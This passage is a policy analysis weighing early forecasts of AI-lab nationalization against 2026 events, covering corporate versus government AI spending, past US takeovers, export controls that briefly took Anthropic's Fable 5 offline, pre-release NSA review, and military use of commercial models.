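Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect about $650 billion in capital spending that year, most of it for AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, and civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. The four companies were planning to spend about forty times as much as the government.

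The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes ordinary cloud computing and the government's leaves out secret programs. The Pentagon asked for far more the following year, with over $50 billion for autonomous warfare, much of it for drones. Even that is less than a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

A crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program would not close the gap either. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output in its most expensive year. The same share of an economy of about $31 trillion is roughly $125 billion, a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. To outspend them, the US government would need a program several times larger than Apollo relative to the economy. It could afford one, since it spends about $7 trillion a year and devoted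 more than a third of national output to the Second World War, but it would have to treat AI almost like a war.

Altman's forecast applies only once governments are serious about superhuman AI. If being serious means giving it wartime priority, that hasn't happened yet, but then the forecast isn't very informative, because a government at war outspends nearly everybody. If a presidential order or a new agency is enough, the evidence so far contradicts the forecast, because the United States had produced both by October 2026 and its companies were still outspending it many times over. A defender could reasonably reply that the president's task force was only two months old.

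Altman's error is understandable. In 2014, the year before he wrote, Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, which a government could have matched with a small part of its defense budget. Hardly anyone in 2015 expected private investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI before it reached human level.

### A century of American takeovers

The US government has taken over private companies many times, so a forecaster in 2013 had a record to consult. Most takeovers followed a war, a strike or a bankruptcy, and most were temporary.

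| Start | What the government took over | Occasion | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Railroads | First World War | Owners regained control in 1920 |
| 1918 | Telephone and telegraph networks | First World War | Owners regained control in 1919 |
| 1946 | Soft coal mines | National strike | Owners regained control in 1947 |
| 1952 | Steel mills | Threatened strike during the Korean War | Supreme Court ruled against the seizure within two months |
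| 1976 | Bankrupt northeastern railroads, as Conrail | Business failure | Government sold its shares in 1987 |
| 2008 | Almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG | Financial crisis | Government sold its last shares in 2012 |
| 2009 | About 60 percent of General Motors | Bankruptcy | Government sold its last shares in 2013 |

None of these was the kind of takeover that Tomasik predicted, in which the state seizes a thriving company for its technology. Atomic energy comes closest. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly over fissile material, and private companies could not run reactors until a 1954 law allowed it. But the government had paid to develop the atomic bomb, so there was no successful private bomb project to confiscate.

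Radio may be a better guide, because the US government controlled a strategic technology and then settled for a friendly private company. The Navy took over or closed most private stations in 1917, and after the war its leaders asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. Congress refused. Naval officers then encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America, which bought the British-controlled firm that dominated American radio. A naval officer attended the new company's board meetings.

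A simple formula can turn such a record into a probability. If an event has not happened in n years, and a forecaster begins with no view about how frequent it is, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next m years is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

In the 109 years from 1917 through 2025, the US government never seized a healthy, leading technology company outside a major war. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of such a seizure in the next ten years is therefore about 8 percent (10/120). A forecaster who looked only at the First World War would reach a much higher figure, because the government took over both the railroads and the telephones within sixteen months of entering it. Much of the disagreement about nationalization is about whether the approach of AGI will feel to the people in charge like a war or like the growth of another large industry. Tomasik's forecast looks poor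 unless it feels like a war.

Sudden attacks can also make a government takeover more likely. Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law that moved airport security screening from private contractors to a federal agency. The government wanted the screening function and could hire its own screeners, so it did not buy the contractors. A frontier lab would be harder to replace this way.

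### Which step failed

The United States came to regard AI as important for security. The Cairo Review mentions reports in June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But Shulman and Armstrong had in mind the ability to disarm a nuclear rival, which goes beyond espionage. No lab had publicly shown that ability, so the strongest reason for a takeover had not yet arisen.

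Officials also knew who the leading labs were and had tested some of their models. The step in which the government learns about the technology was therefore accurate enough, even if officials missed things about particular incidents.

The power to seize a lab is more doubtful. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. Early writers tended to treat "the government" or "the US military" as a single actor, but a president would probably need a statute to take over Anthropic. The Constitution also requires just compensation for property the government takes. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost about a fifth of a year's federal spending. The Cairo Review also lists disputes over liability, intellectual property and antitrust law as obstacles.

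A government could seize the data centers and the model weights, but it could not compel the researchers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Military force might have persuaded some of them to stay and others to leave sooner. A lab without its staff would still be valuable for its existing models, but much less valuable for developing new ones.

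In the argument that governments would take over the labs, the assumption that they would prefer ownership has most clearly failed under the conditions seen so far. The US government obtained access to models, promises of testing and, at times, influence over releases without having to run a company. Officials therefore had little reason to spend trillions of dollars and fight a constitutional dispute for the further control that ownership would bring.

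Tomasik's three exceptions (a surprise explosion, hidden developers and flight abroad) do not explain why the American labs were still private in 2026. The labs were famous and based in the United States, and their executives visited the White House. Tomasik did not list the case that occurred, in which a government knows about the labs, can reach them and decides to work with them.

His weaker forecast, that governments would "at least partner closely with Google", was borne out much better. A close partner has privileges that an ordinary customer lacks, such as testing unreleased models, doing classified work together and discussing launches with senior officials. By 2026 several labs had such ties with the US government, despite Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that neither the president nor the heads of the companies could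 plausibly deny responsibility if things went wrong. The forecast deserves only modest credit, though, because it was easy to guess in 2013 that Washington would work closely with the country's largest technology companies.

Whether Bostrom's remark was right depends on what he meant by "sufficient progress". If progress is sufficient once a model is good enough at hacking for its developer to withhold it from the public, Mythos met the condition in 2026. If he meant that superintelligence was visibly close, it is debatable whether the condition has been met. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help, which is weaker than saying they already do. If "sufficient" means whatever would make a government act, the remark is true by definition, because the condition can never be met without a nationalization. Since Bostrom also wrote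 "could", the remark is too vague to score.

### Two forecasts from 2024

The debate changed after ChatGPT, and two forecasts from 2024 describe the government's likely role in more detail than anything from the early period. Large labs, chip controls and Biden's executive order already existed by then, so these forecasts aren't evidence of the early writers' foresight.

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would recognize the stakes and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He found it implausible that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence on its own. In his scenario the core research team moves to a secure site, and Congress approves enormous sums for chips and power.

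The rival thesis, soft nationalization, followed within months. Its proponents agreed that national security concerns would push the US government to control the labs, but they expected it to do so gradually, with a full takeover only as a last resort. They argued that a takeover might damage the competition that kept America ahead, and that it would be very difficult, legally and practically, in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of participants. They also thought weaker measures would probably give the government what it needed. They grouped those measures into thirteen sets. Some were mild, such as reporting rules and liaison officers inside the labs, while others would have the government choose directors or approve large training runs in advance.

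The two forecasts are closer than their labels suggest. Aschenbrenner did not insist on a formal transfer of ownership and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The forecasts differ mainly on whether the government would concentrate the work. He expected a joint project directed by the national security state, while under the soft nationalization thesis several rival labs could continue under growing government control.

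At the end of 2026 the labs were still separate and competing, and one of them had just gone public. That favors the soft thesis for now, but Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. The Cairo Review judged in June 2026 that soft nationalization was under way and formal nationalization was not close. It expected the government to start by gathering information, then attach conditions to releases, and then bring labs into classified work. In its view, a takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include heavy military dependence on frontier models and a Chinese breakthrough.

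The soft thesis is also hard to refute, because nearly any regulation confirms it if a reporting rule counts as a first step toward nationalization. Its proponents did make one prediction that can be proved wrong, which is that government control would increase over time. That prediction failed for a while in January 2025, when Trump revoked the compulsory reporting scheme. Control increased again in 2026, but the government still had no directors on the labs' boards and no general power to approve training runs. A stricter version of the thesis would include a prediction of which of those powers Washington will hold by a given year.

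### Arguments for and against public ownership now

People calling for public ownership in 2026 want different things. Spencer Ackerman wants public control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold it while other people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives are at risk. Altman's wealth fund is meant to share the money. Sanders wants both, and told reporters that the public needs the ability "to stand up and say no". Some supporters add that decades of publicly funded research made today's models possible, so the public has already paid for part of them.

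A 5 percent stake would do almost nothing to address Ackerman's concern, because a small shareholder cannot stop a dangerous release. A golden share like the one in US Steel could give the government a veto, but it would pay no dividend. Supporters of "a public stake in AI" therefore have to say whether it should come with votes, income or both.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "stake" in yet another sense in September 2026. He called it "very strange" that a private company was building AI and said that the government and the public need "to have a stake" (Rupar, 2026). He gave this as the reason Anthropic had supported regulation, so he seems to have meant a say in decisions rather than shares. He preferred joint governance to control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026), and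 joint governance would also leave his company in business.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. The pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether they are right, because some technologies, such as plutonium production, did turn out to need tight state control.

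A more specific objection is that a government that both owns part of a lab and regulates it would have a conflict of interest, because it would lose money by being strict. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth from $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50 percent stake about $43 billion. The government already has some interest in the labs' success because it taxes their profits, but owning shares would make the conflict larger and favor the companies whose shares it held over smaller rivals that had given it none.

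Ownership also gives power to whoever runs the government. The president would choose the board of Sanders's fund, so control of half the votes in the largest AI companies would depend partly on elections. Sanders sees this as an advantage because voters can remove a president but not Altman or Musk, while opponents such as Kyrylenko see it as a danger. More than a decade earlier, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik had worried about both private and government control. He thought a race among governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to compromise. But he also feared that governments would fail to understand the risks or would use AI for totalitarian purposes.

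## How governments gained a say over releases without owning the labs

The early writers said little about how governments might control labs without owning them. Bostrom remarked that civilian work in sensitive areas "might be regulated or outlawed", but he named no regulator or law. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe mostly left such matters as questions for later researchers. Allen and Chan came closer in 2017, when they concluded from the history of military technology that governments must both promote and restrain commercial activity. Their cautionary example was the Nene, a jet engine that Rolls-Royce sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it, and the copy powered the MiG-15 fighters that American pilots faced in Korea. Governments normally prevent such sales by requiring an export license, and in 2026 the US government applied that requirement to an AI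 model.

Most early proposals for regulation concerned building AI rather than releasing it. Altman's 2015 post, for example, suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers cut off from any network. The writers feared a machine that could outwit its makers, which would be dangerous whether or not anyone sold access to it. They therefore hardly discussed release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a lab offers a model, as a separate subject. It came up in practice in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then released it in stages over nine months, with no government taking part in the decision.

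The sharpest early objection to state approval came from Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI and would have been regulated himself. In *Superintelligence*, a review essay named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to favor heavy regulation and perhaps limiting research to "a small set of government-approved researchers". He saw elitism in this, which he thought Yudkowsky expressed more openly. He also argued that Bostrom's formal arguments showed only that terrible outcomes were possible, while informal discussion often treated them as likely. And he thought many of the dangers were specific to AI designed to maximize a reward. If he was right, a rule that let officials choose who may do research would be too broad and would rest on a risk of unknown size.

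### From a company's choice to a president's order

In 2026 the US government acquired a large say over releases in less than a year, by several routes.

| When | What happened | Who decided | Authority | Could the lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Mythos Preview went to about 40 organizations only | Anthropic | Control of its own product | Nobody had ordered it |
| June 2 | Order created pre-release access of up to 30 days | President Trump | General presidential powers | Yes |
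| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide | Commerce Department | Export control law | Only by breaking the law or winning in court |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 went to a small group of partners only | OpenAI, at the administration's request | None made public | In law, yes |
| Reported December 6 | Several models rejected or pulled back | Trump administration | Not disclosed | Not known |

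Anthropic made the first of these decisions alone. It released Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, saying the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for a broad release. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* noted that some people doubted this explanation. A lab also advertises its product by calling it dangerous, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) connects such warnings with the labs' need to raise enormous sums.

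The Cairo Review argues that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic did concede that somebody should restrict access, but a company can believe this and still think it is the best judge of who should have access.

Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials a role in that judgment. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, so officials see it when almost nobody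 outside the lab has it. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, so a developer could decline. The length of the window was disputed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

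Lawyers doubted early on that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) warned clients that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could become expectations companies would have to meet. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives already believed officials expected early access and constant consultation about major launches.

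The administration said it had finished the detailed framework on August 1, but it did not publish it. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for information about the framework's contents, legal basis and participating companies. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), asserts that the framework has no legal authority. A truly voluntary program needs little, so the lack of authority matters if companies cannot in practice stay out, which the secrecy makes hard to judge. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not identify the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

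### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Officials cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards and barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

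In the letter, Commerce used a little-known power in the export rules. It can privately notify one company that it needs a license to export a particular item, and the requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

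The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

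The department's best reply is that access lets the technology leak through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this reply weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct the original code from it. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He added that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

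Refusing was difficult even though the government's authority was doubtful. Willfully violating the export control law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and Congress exempted decisions under that law from most ordinary judicial review. Anthropic complied within hours. The legal challenge that the Harvard Law Review essay describes came from a customer, Legion Legaltech, which sued on June 23.

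The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the export control. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the problem, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding, and objects that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It does not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model. The company added that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

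Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a clear and fair process. Its chief executive had argued for this days before the letter arrived.

The restriction ended in stages. In a June 26 letter, Commerce let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept Fable 5 restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring that the model had "alignment"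 with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. It also promised to assign engineers to help the government's testers, report serious misuse quickly and set aside a significant amount of compute for government research. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. Even so, the government gave up a requirement it might have struggled to defend in court and obtained more than the June 2 order had asked for.

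Critics objected mainly to the method. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before it used export law to the same effect. Rasser (2026) objected in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials had no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy. The episode supports his argument. Officials had reviewed Fable 5 before launch, but the review produced no formal decision that Anthropic, its customers or another department could rely on.

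### What the cloud companies did

The report that led to the letter came from researchers at Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells access to its models and develops its own. A company in that position knows more about a lab than most outsiders do and has more reasons to help or harm it.

The Cairo Review infers that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", sharing control over releases with labs and governments. Amazon had a smaller role in the Fable case, where it supplied information and Commerce made the decision, but that information had unusual influence. CEPA objected that the government had disabled a reviewed model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

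Cloud companies could exercise more power than Amazon did in June. A lab that rents its data centers cannot keep a model running if the cloud company obeys an order to switch it off, so officials can put pressure on the cloud company as well as the lab. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began working with Anthropic on a common scale for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards. If officials adopt that scale, these companies will have helped decide when the government should step in. Early writers usually imagined an AI project as a single organization with its own computers, and gave suppliers no such role.

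### Approved customers and unpublished reviews

On June 26, while Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any published order. The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026) reported that the first users were a small group of vetted partners whose details the authorities had received. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

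OpenAI could legally have refused, because the June order was voluntary and its framework was still unfinished. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had shown that it could take a competitor's best models offline in an evening. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, and the company may have shared their concern. Still, the Fable letter must have made even a polite request harder to refuse.

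Six months later, an Axios article suggested that such interventions might be more common. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on December 6, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei compared the practice to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He also reported that the government asked labs to pause some work on cryptography.

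VandeHei named no models, dates or legal authority. "Several" may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the report adds less than it seems to. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a launch or that they told a lab to improve its safeguards. If officials did stop models unknown to the public, they went well beyond a voluntary order that explicitly does not require approval before release, and the labs complied without protesting publicly. The report is credible on the general point, because the June order gave the NSA a central role and the agency has code-breaking expertise that civilian testers lack, but it is not enough to establish how many models were blocked.

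### How the forecasts fared

Bostrom's sentence about regulation, like his remark about nationalization, is too vague to score, because no outcome could prove a "might" wrong. A firmer version would predict that leaders restrict civilian AI work in sensitive areas once they take the danger seriously, and that prediction is partly correct. The US government did restrict civilian models in a sensitive area, cybersecurity. But it restricted their distribution and left the research alone, and officials acted because of the danger of hacking, not superintelligence.

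Goertzel worried about government-approved researchers, but the government approved customers instead. The closest case to what he feared came in June, when Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's own newest models for two weeks. His complaint about elitism was more accurate than his forecast of where it would apply, because a company and then a group of officials chose, mostly in private, which organizations could use the strongest hacking tools.

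The verdict scale cannot score the lesson Allen and Chan offered, but their method pointed in the right direction. Anyone who looked up how Washington treats commercial technology with military uses would have found export controls. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, a policy it largely abandoned by 2000. An observer with no theory of intelligence explosions could have guessed in 2015 that the government would try something similar with AI, so early writers who overlooked the possibility did worse than that observer would have.

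The encryption controls failed because anyone could copy the software. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so one letter could end access to it worldwide. This also followed from the shift from personal computers to data centers. If powerful AI had remained something researchers could run at home, a government that wanted control would have had to watch them or seize the project. Hosted models gave it an easier option, which disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese labs do.

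### A substitute for ownership, for now

The government had gained an intermittent veto over releases, though no court had confirmed its legal basis. By the summer, some observers thought the government's authority was settled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, fables and hard truths about AI governance* concluded that the government, not companies, would determine which models are too dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Both somewhat overstate the government's control, since Anthropic limited Mythos without being told to, and labs still chose what to build and when to offer it.

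The Cairo Review predicts a gradual escalation in which such a veto is one stage and each dispute leads to demands for more authority. The events of June fit this prediction, since Anthropic came out of the restriction with more obligations than before.

But more control need not end in ownership. Since 1954 the United States has licensed private companies to run nuclear reactors. The industry is one of the most tightly regulated in the country, yet the government has not felt a need to nationalize it. A government that can stop a dangerous release has less reason to buy the company. This suggests that control over releases is more likely to replace nationalization than to lead to it.

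This arrangement is not yet a stable substitute for ownership. A court could rule that using a model is not an export, or a new president could drop the voluntary scheme as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules. Foreign customers also have reasons to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight. These pressures favor a licensing law with published criteria more than a takeover. The labs have asked Congress for such a law in various forms.

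The arrangement would be strained in a different way if officials began to fear what a model does inside the lab. Control over releases does not cover a system that a company keeps for its own research. The early writers cared most about that case, because an intelligence explosion would begin there. A government that took this risk seriously would need inspectors in the building, power over training runs, or ownership. The first two would require authority that it did not clearly have at the end of 2026.

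## Whether advanced AI would come from or go to the military

While the Commerce Department was keeping Fable 5 offline in June 2026, other parts of the US government were using Anthropic's models for espionage and, reportedly, for war. Early writers expected close ties between AI and the military, but they often failed to separate the question of who would build advanced AI from the question of who would use it. The atomic bomb made the two easy to confuse, because the US Army ran the project that built the first bombs and then dropped them. Military aircraft, however, are built by private companies and flown by air forces. By the end of 2026, AI looked much more like the aircraft industry.

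### What the early writers expected

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik expected the military to seize a private AI project only "if the US military isn't already ahead" through secret work of its own. Cryptography offered a good precedent for such a lead. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. Academics published the idea in 1976, and GCHQ admitted its earlier discovery only in 1997.

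Tomasik called robots in general a "reasonable candidate" for where AGI would first emerge, because a robot needs clear goals and must act effectively in the world, while Google's search and Facebook's image classification can work with narrower abilities. He separately named military robotics as one of the most likely causes of a robot arms race, but he never predicted that AGI would come from military robots.

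Shulman and Armstrong were more interested in what AI would do for its owner, mainly speeding up research. They also imagined a state as the builder, launching an "AI Manhattan Project", and asked how far its "in-house" systems might get ahead of competitors.

Allen and Chan had better evidence in 2017, when they reported that companies and universities were making most of the advances in AI and that private funding was far larger than the government's. They still thought AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft or computers had, and said that existing machine learning could automate much of the work of analyzing satellite images and defending networks. In their view, the military would have to get much of its AI from people building it for other customers.

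### Commercial labs built it

The leading models came from companies, which trained them first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. None of the leading labs began as a military project. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

Robots have so far got their general abilities from these models. In July 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to produce robot movements. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62 percent of tests on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. People still dispute whether the systems of 2026 amount to AGI, so the condition in Tomasik's robot forecast has not strictly been met, but the evidence so far is strongly against the forecast. He underestimated how much a system could learn from text. Enormous quantities of text were already available, while engineers had to collect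 robot data one movement at a time.

The remark about a secret lead is too vague to score as he worded it, because it is conditional. A firmer forecast, that the military or the NSA would secretly be ahead of the companies, looks wrong. In 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly with help from the company's engineers, and it would have had little reason to do so if it had a better model of its own. A secret model could still exist, but training it would take a lot of electricity. The NSA's best-known data center, in Utah, was designed for 65 megawatts, about a fifteenth of the power of Colossus 2. The agency could rent commercial capacity instead, but then people at the cloud company would probably know.

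### Why government programs did not keep the lead

The US government once dominated AI in the sense that it paid for much of the research. DARPA supported the main American AI laboratories from the 1960s, and a DARPA project begun in 2003 led to Siri, the voice assistant whose developer Apple bought in 2010. Tomasik's list of government breakthroughs omits the closest precedent, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The initiative, which included a driverless military vehicle, aimed at machine intelligence and fell far short.

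The government had enough money to take part in the start of the current AI boom, but missed it. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about $5 million of computing time to train GPT-3, the 2020 model that convinced many researchers of the value of scale. The Pentagon spends that much in about four minutes. But a program manager would have had to bet on a method that many experts doubted. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind were willing to make that bet. The early writers' circle helped DeepMind, whose founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that the Singularity Institute ran.

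Once the method worked, revenue made it hard for the government to catch up with the companies. A lab sells access to one model, raises money based on expected sales, and spends it on training the next. A government program has no sales and depends on yearly appropriations. The Pentagon begins drafting a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and in that time the labs replace their best models several times.

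By late 2024, the government's best computer was no longer the obvious place to train a frontier model. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, became the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer that November. It cost about $600 million and has roughly 44,000 processors of the type used for AI. Musk's xAI had already installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis. The two machines have different designs and purposes, so their chip counts are only roughly comparable.

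AI researchers went to private companies because they had the chips and paid more. The federal government's general pay scale topped out at about $195,000 in 2025, the year Altman said Meta was offering some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Government contractors can pay more than the federal scale, but nowhere near $100 million. Security clearance requirements also make government recruitment harder because many leading AI researchers are not US citizens.

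Data mattered less at first, since anyone could collect text from the web. The companies gained an advantage later, when hundreds of millions of people began using their products and showing them where the models failed. An intelligence agency has satellite images and intercepted messages that no company can get, but the law restricts how the agency may use many of them, and this data is most useful for narrow tasks.

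Militaries have continued to build systems for such tasks. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, notes that Israel has used its Gospel and Lavender systems for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets. A military can build specialized tools like these without matching the labs' spending.

### From bans to contracts

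At the start of 2024, several leading AI companies still had broad rules against military work. They had dropped or greatly narrowed most of those rules by the time the Pentagon signed its large contracts in 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| November 2024 | Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies; Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offered Claude to intelligence and defense agencies, including for secret data |
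| December 2024 | OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced joint work on defense against drones |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| June 2025 | OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million; Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI |

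Google had made its pledge after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage. When it dropped the pledge, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Critics thought companies were abandoning promises once they became inconvenient. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described the Future of Life Institute's summer safety index, which found that the industry was reversing its bans on military use. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, ranking Anthropic first overall but singling it out for "questionable military engagements".

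The four contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon committed to pay much less up front. When it signed OpenAI's contract, it committed only about $2 million of a possible $200 million. Even the full $200 million would have been about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The labs therefore did not depend on the Pentagon for money, though a military contract can bring influence and goodwill in Washington.

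Military use soon went beyond office work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions reports that US forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon then barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. The military changed suppliers but did not take over building the models itself.

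Allen and Chan correctly forecast that the military would draw on commercial AI. They deserve only moderate credit, because the Pentagon had set up Project Maven three months before they published. Their examples were still well chosen, because the two most important cases of 2026 are in image analysis and computer security.

### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as software that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir, a data analysis company, developed it into the Maven Smart System. According to Klare, the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system suggests which unit should strike and with what weapon. After an attack, it can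 process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

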